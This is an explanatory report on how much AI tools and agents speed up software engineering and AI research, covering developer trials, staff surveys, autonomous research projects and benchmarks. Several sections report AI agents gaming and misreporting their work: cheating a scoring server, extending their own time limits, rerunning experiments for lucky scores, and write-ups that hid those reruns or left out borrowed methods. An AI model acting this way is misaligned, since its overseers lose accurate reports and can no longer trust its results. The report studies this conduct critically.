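Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they still thought it had cut their time by 20%. On a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, they believed they were taking 80 minutes with it but were actually taking 119. Experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting a time saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

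Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output, and doing nothing visible on the screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported having to make major changes to clean up its code. Inexperience with Cursor doesn't seem to explain the result, since developers who had used it before slowed down about as much.

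The reason they felt faster is less clear. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so their sense of time was not poor in general. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and people may mistake easier work for quicker work. In the Copilot trial, however, participants underestimated the measured gain, guessing that the tool made them 35% more productive.

### Why the results differ

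| Trial | Tool | People and work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot, 2022 | 95 freelancers, one small new program | 56% less time |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot, 2022–2023 | 4,867 company developers, ordinary work | 26% more pull requests |
| Paradis and colleagues | Google's internal tools, 2024 | 96 Google engineers, one task in unfamiliar code | 21% less time |
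| Becker and colleagues | Cursor with Claude, early 2025 | 16 open-source developers, their own tasks in familiar code | 19% more time |

Familiarity with the code probably matters more here than the quality of the tools, which can't explain why the group with the most capable models got the worst result. AI can shorten the hour a newcomer may need to find where a change belongs, but somebody who has worked on the project for five years already knows. Becker and colleagues found that their developers slowed down more on the tasks they knew best, although the sample was too small to be sure. The developers also complained that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge, such as why the project does something in an unusual way.

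Task length explains only part of the difference in results. The METR tasks averaged two hours, only a little longer than Google's task. They were harder for AI because they involved huge codebases with strict rules for documentation, tests and style. The web server, by contrast, was small and self-contained, and the models had probably seen many similar programs in training.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Cui and colleagues found a 26% increase in pull requests, but pull requests vary in size, so developers did not necessarily get 26% more done. Commits, which also vary in size, rose by only 14%, an increase that was not clearly different from zero.

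Engineers at an AI company maintain large internal systems that they know well, and they also write many small scripts for new experiments. So even in early 2025, AI could have slowed them down on the first kind of work and sped them up on the second.

### When developers refused to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code were spreading quickly. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

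METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from \$150 an hour to \$50, which probably made people less willing to accept the inconvenience.

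Suppose a developer has ten jobs that each take two hours by hand. AI saves no time on seven of them and cuts the other three to half an hour each, which reduces the total from 20 hours to 15.5, a saving of 22.5%. If the developer submits only the seven jobs that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will find no saving.

The first trial also had this problem to some extent. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI, and that large, open-ended projects had been harder to submit. The 19% figure may therefore overstate how much AI slowed those developers' work as a whole.

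Two other difficulties were new. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others started an agent on one task and worked on something else while it ran, so they couldn't easily say how long the first task had taken. If an agent works for an hour and its user spends ten minutes instructing and checking it, the time spent on the task could reasonably be recorded as either an hour or ten minutes.

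METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, and that its estimates are likely too low. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the newer models as causing "material acceleration". METR seems right about the direction of the change, because the ten returning developers had been slower with AI as a group and now appeared to be faster, and the missing tasks were mostly ones where people expected AI to help. But METR calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

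The developers who refused were giving up paid work to keep their tools, which is evidence that people like working with AI. The refusals don't prove large gains, because many developers in the first trial also kept using Cursor, even though AI had made them slower on average.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, which might persuade people to follow the rules. Another option is to give everyone the same tasks, but the work would then be artificial, as it was in the Copilot trial. Assigning each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer enthusiasts would sign up.

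### Evidence on newer agents

There is no reliable trial of the agents of 2026, so the best evidence comes from large companies' records. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed Microsoft engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the second week of January 2026. A statistical model predicted how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the tools, based on the output of colleagues who never adopted either one. Over the next four months, the adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval from 15% to 34%.

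This gain is relative to older AI tools, not to working without AI, because Microsoft's engineers had Copilot in their editors for years beforehand. The gain also lasted. The estimate was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, and the difference could be due to chance.

The engineers chose whether to adopt an agent, so the result is less secure than a randomized one. Murphy-Hill and colleagues checked for bias by pretending that the rollout had happened in October 2025, and found no false effect. That makes it less likely that adopters were already pulling ahead of their colleagues, but it doesn't rule out that some took up an agent in January because they were about to start a project with a lot of coding. Similarly, engineers merged 50% more in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use one, but a busy week of coding would raise both agent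 use and the amount merged.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared three generations of tools using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Commits rose by 40% with code completion, by 140% once developers also had agents that work with them interactively, and by 180% with agents that work on their own. With this last generation, the number of projects rose by only 50% and software releases by 30%. This study wasn't randomized either, but it suggests that newer tools raise coding activity much more than the early trials found, and that most of the increase doesn't reach users as finished software.

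*(Im)Paired Programming*, a randomized study by Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (July 2026), had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some worked with an agent that edited their code, and the others with a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about how their own code worked. When all the students then had to extend their games without the agent, the agent group's advantage largely disappeared.

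The participants were students, and the agent used GPT-4.1, a model more than a year old by then. Still, an engineer who doesn't understand code she wrote with AI may lose some of the time she saved when she has to change it later, and a trial that times only the first task won't measure that loss.

### What staff surveys can show

Asking engineers how much AI helps them is much easier than testing it. In late 2025, 132 Anthropic engineers reported a 50% boost in productivity in a company survey, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*. In the company's assessment of Claude Opus 4.5, published at around the same time, heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 times and a mean of more than 3. The gap indicates that a few people gave very high answers. The Opus 4.5 survey and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, according to METR (2026). Anthropic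 later polled 130 people about its Mythos model.

Anthropic also used a staff survey in its February 2026 *Risk Report* to support its argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument and found the survey provided little evidence. It objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and pointed to its own finding that people are badly calibrated on such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in such a small sample. METR still agreed with the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. But it said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it.

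METR then surveyed a larger group of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked separately how much faster they worked and how much more valuable their work had become, because doing small jobs that engineers used to skip can raise speed a lot while adding little value. The median answer was 3 times for speed, but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how METR worded the question.

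Even the answers about value may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could examine the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported lower gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. The sample is also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

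Respondents recalled that AI tools had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. At about the same time, developers in METR's first trial believed the tools had cut their working time by 20%, which would have made them 1.25 times as fast, but they were in fact slower. The survey covered different people doing different work, so its respondents may have been right about themselves, but the similarity is a reason to treat their estimate with caution.

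The first trial gives a rough idea of how far off a self-reported doubling of speed could be. Developers in that trial thought AI cut a 100-minute job to 80 minutes, but the job took 119 minutes with AI, about 1.5 times as long as they believed. If people misjudge by the same proportion today, a reported doubling is a real speedup of about 1.3. If they misjudge by the same 39 percentage points of the original time, the speedup is about 1.1. If they underestimate the speedup, as the freelancers did with Copilot, the true figure is above 2. Two trials with older tools aren't enough to determine which correction applies.

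A self-reported doubling is therefore reasonable evidence that staff find the tools useful, but weak evidence of how much faster they work. Using it in a forecast as a researcher uplift of 2 would be a mistake. Kwa's estimate for METR from Anthropic's merged code also came out above 2, which offers some support, but low-value work can inflate both figures.

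## What happened when AI systems were given whole research projects?

The engineers in those trials and surveys still decided what to work on and fitted AI's contributions into their work. Since 2024, several groups have given AI systems whole research projects, from the first idea to the finished result.

### How the AI Scientist works

The best-known of these systems is the AI Scientist, built by Sakana AI and researchers at several universities. It does only machine learning research, where experiments run entirely on computers. Sakana announced the first version in *The AI Scientist* (2024) and a more independent one in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025). Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe both. A project goes through six stages:

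1. A language model proposes ideas in a field that the user names, each with a hypothesis and an experimental plan. It searches a database of papers and drops ideas that are too close to published work.
2. The model writes the code for the experiments.
3. Like other coding agents, it runs the code and fixes crashes. It also takes notes on the results.
4. The model plots the results. In the newer version, a model that can read images checks the plots for faults such as missing labels.
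5. The model writes the paper from its notes and searches the database again for work to cite.
6. An automated reviewer, also a language model, scores the paper.

In the template-based mode, the user supplies a working program that trains a small model, such as one that imitates Shakespeare letter by letter. The AI Scientist edits this program and runs up to five experiments, one after another. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its language model, it turned 81 of 154 ideas into complete papers for about \$10 to \$15 each.

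In the open-ended mode, the system writes its own starting code and explores many versions of the experiment at once. It repeatedly picks several versions, repairs the ones that crashed and tries to improve the ones that worked. It first gets a prototype running, then tunes the hyperparameters, then runs the main experiments, and finally removes parts of the method one at a time to see which matter. After each step, a language model picks the best version as the starting point for the next. Each experiment can take up to an hour, and a whole paper takes from several hours to more than 15.

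Yamada and colleagues tested the automated reviewer on past submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. For papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in the model's training data, its accuracy averaged 66% across accepted and rejected papers. Two panels of human reviewers agreed about as well in an experiment at another conference. But the automated reviewer was much more lenient. It accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while the second human panel accepted 17% of those the first had rejected. The team's evidence that newer language models write better papers comes from this reviewer's scores. The scores may still rank papers correctly, but they are a poor guide to whether a paper is good enough to publish.

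### One paper passed peer review

The team also submitted three papers from the open-ended version to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organizers' consent. Workshops have lower standards than the main conference, and this one accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the conference. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which ones.

One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance and in the top 45% of submissions. The organizers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as planned for any AI-generated paper. The other two fell short of acceptance. At a 70% acceptance rate, about two of three typical submissions would have been accepted.

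Nobody edited the papers, but people chose which ones to submit. The system generated 161 ideas for the workshop, and the team picked three. It then made 30 attempts at the experiments for those ideas and wrote 37 manuscripts from the attempts the team selected. Yamada and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same three papers without this filtering, among many worse ones. But somebody would still have had to find them, and recognizing a promising result is part of research. On the scale from AL0 to AL5, the system wrote each paper at AL5, but people did much of the selection.

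The successful paper reported a negative result. The system had tried to help a small recurrent network handle new combinations of arithmetic operations. It added a penalty for large changes in the network's internal representations from one step to the next, but the penalty didn't help and sometimes made the network worse. Reviewers liked the clear failure, which suited a workshop on disappointing results, but wanted a better explanation of why the penalty should have worked. They also noted that the system had tested only one type of network on artificial problems.

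The reviewers missed a more serious fault. The team examined the code and found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data. The experiment was supposed to measure how the network handled new problems, so even the negative result is unreliable. The paper was also unclear about which representations the penalty applied to, and the reviewer who gave it a 7 misidentified them. The paper credited the invention of its network type to a 2016 textbook instead of the 1997 paper that introduced it. The team judged one of the three papers good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

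Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, had already found similar faults in the template-based version. They asked it for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems. Coding errors stopped 5 of its 12 experiments, and one of the others "improved" accuracy but used more computing, when the goal was to use less. The system classified well-known techniques as new, and several manuscripts contained made-up numbers. Beel and colleagues compared the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, though they considered the system a big step forward. They used GPT-4o, which completed far fewer papers than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Sakana's tests, so a better model would probably have produced better results.

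In one paper, the AI Scientist proposed a study very similar to one that a human team later published in a physics journal to some acclaim. Yamada and colleagues say the human team carried out the idea more effectively.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, gave an agent a much narrower project in March 2026. His published setup, *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), has three main files. The first prepares the data and measures the score, and the agent may not change it. The second is a short script that trains a small language model, and the agent may change anything in it, including the architecture and the optimizer. In the third, a person writes instructions in plain English.

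The agent edits the training script, trains the model for exactly five minutes on one GPU, and checks the score. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it discards the change and tries another. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

Karpathy let an agent run for two days, and it conducted about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, according to Kahn's *The Karpathy Loop* (2026). Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model and measured how long eight GPUs needed to train it to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026). Some of the improvements corrected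 oversights in Karpathy's code, such as a missing scaling factor in the attention calculation. A further round of changes cut the time to 1.65 hours, according to the software company Apidog.

The improvements carried over from a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one. That is encouraging, but the larger model still costs only about \$48 to train, and the training code of a leading model is much longer than Karpathy's 630 lines. He acknowledges that the job is "a lot more complex at scale".

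The training script comes from Karpathy's *nanochat* project, which has a leaderboard. Shortly before the agent's results, Karpathy and another contributor had cut the leaderboard time from 2.76 hours to 2.02 by switching to a better dataset. That 27% reduction is larger than the 18% from both rounds of autoresearch together. The agent couldn't have found this improvement, because the data was in the file it wasn't allowed to change. The searches behind MobileNetV3 had the same limitation.

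The loop also compares single runs, so it can keep a change that only helped by chance. In *AutoScientists* (2026), nine cooperating agents worked on the same task but retested promising changes with several random seeds. They kept only 7 improvements from 75 experiments, which together lowered the score from 0.998 to 0.978. That drop is about 20 times the usual random variation, so luck can't explain the total gain.

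### Is it more than automated search?

Some critics said Karpathy had reinvented the automated tuning and architecture search that companies had used for years. He replied that the older architecture searches were "totally useless by comparison", because his agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet. The agent can change more than those searches could, but most of its ideas may still come from people.

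The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, gives some evidence. METR (2026) classified all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Four credited an AI agent alongside a person, and none contained a deep new idea. One agent did find that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a problem people had overlooked for months. METR warns against concluding that agents have shallower ideas than people, because most recent human records were similar and four cases are very few. The records also don't include how many attempts failed or how much direction people gave the agents.

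The AI company Prime Intellect later put far more computing into a version of the contest in which competitors can change little besides the optimizer and its settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that agents using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. The best run reached the target in 2,930 training steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. It used a tuned combination of methods that human competitors had recently published. When the company required the agents to use only new ideas in one phase, neither agent improved on the starting point.

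### Anthropic's alignment project

Anthropic gave its agents more freedom, on a problem in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to supervise systems whose work they can't fully judge. Researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model teach a stronger one. They measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

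$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's score}-\text{teacher's score}}{\text{best possible score}-\text{teacher's score}}$$

The best possible score is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. For example, the PGR is 0.25 if the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 65% and the best possible score is 80%.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher model with 0.5 billion weights and a student model with 4 billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about \$18,000, or \$22 per agent-hour.

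People chose the problem and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. The agents proposed the ideas, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings in a forum. Without separate directions, they soon converged on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score. They were also less effective when given a fixed sequence of steps, because they no longer tried a small test before a full training run.

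The comparison with people favors the agents in several ways. The researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code. The agents also worked many more hours. They could check their score on the test data as often as they liked, so part of the 0.97 may come from fitting that test. But this can't explain all of it, because the best method also worked on other data. With its settings retuned, it reached 0.94 on judging math answers and 0.47, still twice the human baseline, on judging code. The second method the team tried scored 0.75 on math but made the results worse on code.

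The team also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, in Anthropic's own training system. It improved the score by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Anthropic's summary of the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), says this was the agents' most effective method. According to the full report, however, the method had reached a PGR of 0.78, so the team may not have tested the best one at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the method badly, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

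### Cheap scores and short experiments

The two clearest successes, Karpathy's autoresearch and Anthropic's project, each had a single automatic score and short experiments. Autoresearch runs took five minutes each, and Anthropic's took less than two hours. AlphaEvolve's best results came from problems with the same advantages. A 97% failure rate hardly matters when 700 five-minute runs cost about \$175 at \$3 per GPU-hour, not counting the agent itself.

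A computer can't score a paper as easily, because a paper's value depends on whether the question was interesting and the experiment answered it. That may be why the AI Scientist's results were less impressive, but it also used older models, so the difference doesn't show how much easy scoring matters.

Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's project as a case of AI beating human experts at safety research. They are right, but Anthropic deliberately chose a problem with an objective score, and says most alignment problems are much less clear-cut. If agents can produce ideas this easily, the company expects the harder job to be designing tests that measure the right thing.

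Agents can also learn more from a failed experiment than older search programs could. If a promising method fails because its learning rate is too high, an evolutionary search receives only the bad score and may abandon the method. Wen and colleagues found that an agent could read the training log, identify the problem and try again with a lower rate. They observed this during development, not in a controlled comparison.

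### How the projects went wrong

In Anthropic's math task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer every time. In the coding task, where the student was supposed to judge whether a program worked, agents ran the program instead. Agents also got correct answers from the scoring server by submitting the same predictions twice with one answer changed and seeing which version scored higher. The researchers had tried to make the tasks hard to cheat on but had predicted none of these tricks. They disqualified the results where they caught cheating. Limiting the number of submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was extremely low, around ten for hundreds of hours of work.

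The AI Scientist had similar problems. In some language experiments, its code let the model see the words it was supposed to predict, so its impressive scores were meaningless. When an experiment ran over its time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster.

Agents can also inflate a score by repeating an experiment until they get a lucky result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) found that two newer models did this.

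AI systems also made errors in interpreting results. One AI Scientist paper reported a "3.3% improvement" when its error measure had risen from 0.090 to 0.093. At Prime Intellect, Claude wrongly reported that the rival agent, Codex, had never checked its results with different random seeds during one phase. Claude had missed the files from those checks because they had unexpected names.

Agents also gave up too early. After 47 hours of Prime Intellect's first session, Claude said it had run out of options and stopped. A person told it to continue two and a half hours later. Its best result in that session was about 3,100 steps. Later sessions reached 2,930, although by then it could also use newer human ideas. Agents sometimes tested a new optimizer without first adjusting the learning rate, then dropped it when it did badly. Codex rarely stopped, but it could spend hours on small variations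 of the same settings. The staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

Human supervision adds to the cost of automated research. Beel and colleagues paid \$6 to \$15 to generate each paper, but each also took about 3.5 hours of human work. At \$50 an hour, that work would cost \$175, and a check thorough enough to find overlapping test data would cost more.

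## How do AI agents compare with human researchers on the same tasks?

In most of these projects, nobody gave human researchers the same problem, time and computing power, so it is hard to tell whether they would have done better. Several benchmarks make the comparison more directly. Agents now do very well when the goal and the scoring are fixed, and much worse when they have to decide what counts as a good result.

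### Engineering with a fixed goal

OpenAI's MLE-bench, released in October 2024, tests AI agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. An agent gets the data, a description of the problem and 24 hours on one GPU, and the benchmark ranks its result against the original human leaderboard. In a contest with more than 1,000 teams, an agent must place in the top 10% to win a bronze medal. The best agent at the time, which used OpenAI's o1-preview model, won a medal in 16.9% of the competitions. A system called ML-Master 2.0 had reached 56.4% by the start of 2026, and newer models have probably gone higher. The human teams often had weeks instead of a day, but some of them competed years ago with much weaker software.

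RE-Bench, which METR released a month later, compared people and agents under equal conditions. METR built seven research engineering tasks, such as making a kernel run faster, and collected 71 attempts by 61 machine learning experts, who had eight hours each. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could write and test code more than ten times faster but were worse at building on what they had learned.

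Those agents used o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current models would do far better. It is less clear whether people would still overtake current models with more time. METR (2026) notes that most benchmarks for AI research have no human baseline, or only a human score after 8 or 40 hours.

In PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers without the original code. OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to split the task into 8,316 small requirements, each graded by a language model. The best agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On three of the papers, PhD students reached 41% after 48 hours of work, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1. As in RE-Bench, the agent led at first, but people overtook it after about a day. These scores are also out of date. A better guide to current models is a follow-up to Epoch AI's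 InnovationEval, described below, in which agents already knew the paper they had to match.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

A medal rate can't be compared with a replication score, so METR measures tasks by how long they take people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR has over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, including those from RE-Bench. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. (It uses the geometric mean, so times of one hour and four hours average to two.) An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

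$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.6. The curve then gives it a 77% chance on a half-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes.

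A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish several times faster. An agent's success rate also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer. An employee who knows the code would need less time, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do that employee's full day of work.

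| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | About 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | 71 hours, which METR does not consider robust |

From 2019 to the end of 2025, the horizon doubled about every 196 days, according to METR (2026). Recent growth has been faster, with a doubling time of four months according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

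### Why long horizons are hard to measure

The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the model passed almost every task in METR's test, so its horizon depends on a handful of results on the longest tasks. METR has few very long tasks, and it had to guess how long humans would take on many of them.

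The problem became much worse with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that the estimate depended heavily on how it treated problematic runs. R&D World reported that discarding those runs removed the data for several long tasks and gave an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours on this set of tasks as unreliable.

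Adding longer tasks would help, but human experts have to do them first to establish how long they take. Timing two experts on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, and more if some attempts failed.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler, a LessWrong user, reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowing for errors in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the times from successful attempts alone understate how hard the tasks are. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder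 tasks, which would affect the trend itself, but this remains untested.

Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted more flexible curves to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

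METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike much of a researcher's work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that call for judgment. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

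### Which experiments are worth running?

Taste in choosing experiments is easier to test than other kinds of judgment, because a researcher with good taste runs more informative experiments and so needs less compute to reach the same result on a given problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured taste this way on eight unpublished tasks, in areas such as choosing training data and modeling human preferences.

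To separate research taste from coding skill, the study split the work between two agents. The model under test described each experiment in words, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The 24 human experts, some recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, worked through the same coding agent and had the same limit of 40 hours on one GPU. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

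The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the compute the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needed. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest, 2.3, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At 2.3, a model needs about 17 hours to match a score that took the expert 40 hours. A run with Opus 5.5 cost \$282 on average, compared with \$9,123 for a human expert.

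The multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since. But the final scores, measured relative to the expert's, have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The two trends can differ because progress on a task slows as the work goes on. A model that matches the expert in half the time may gain only a little more in the other half.

The transcripts show weaknesses that the multiplier does not measure. The strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality, and it found no truly new component in those or in the human submissions. Most people combined published methods, as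 the better models did, which may be the sensible approach with 40 hours on one GPU.

The models also had a score to work toward. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. No experts attempted this version, so their performance might have fallen as much.

TasteVal supplies the research problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose one. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, came closer to testing this by giving six leading models seven recent papers on language processing and asking for follow-up experiments. The models proposed 415, and AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. When the models ranked their own proposals, their top choices were better than a random pick, but Kanke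 could not show that they were better than the experiment each model had written down first.

### Inventing a training method

InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test from October 2026, had agents carry out a whole research project. Owen and Bye gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing recipe for the later stage of training, when a model learns from its attempts at tasks. Each agent had to come up with a new method that beat the recipe, testing and revising its ideas until it succeeded or gave up. It had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about \$7,500 at the rate used in TasteVal, and no internet access.

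Owen and Bye measured how much of the improvement from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) the agents could achieve with a method of their own. SDPO, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes, comes from a recent paper that neither of the agents' models had seen.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and part of its gain came from something the rules did not allow. Without that part, and with equal running times, the figure was 15%. Even that seems to have come from older methods that Sol knew. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

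Fable 5 and Sol both made their work look better in their write-ups than it was. Both had repeated experiments until they got a lucky result, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model, but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out. Both agents described their mechanisms at length, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. A research manager would have had to check everything, losing much of the benefit of delegating.

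GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out before Owen and Bye had finished. Both had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so for them the test was closer to replication. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but gave up after several bad results. In a separate experiment, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the agents had trouble making a known idea work as well as coming up with one.

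The 15% comes from only one paper, so we can't tell whether it is typical. SDPO may be unusually hard to match, or agents may be poorly suited to this kind of problem. Comparing agents with a published success also sets a high standard. If 50 research teams look for a better training method and only the best result becomes well known, a typical team might also achieve only 15% of that result. A fairer baseline would be the results of several people given the same 3,000 GPU-hours and no knowledge of SDPO, but that would be expensive.

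The test also goes out of date quickly, as happened with the newer models. Each new generation has to be tested on a paper too recent to be in its training data, so a change in scores could come from the choice of paper. Owen and Bye plan to repeat the method more widely. For now, the result is good evidence that these agents couldn't reliably do this kind of research in 2026, but the 15% doesn't measure how much of AI research they can do.

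### Work without a score

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, which is mostly researching AI, not building models. In February 2026, Ho gave AI several of his own tasks, and it failed them all. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the results as they would an employee's work.

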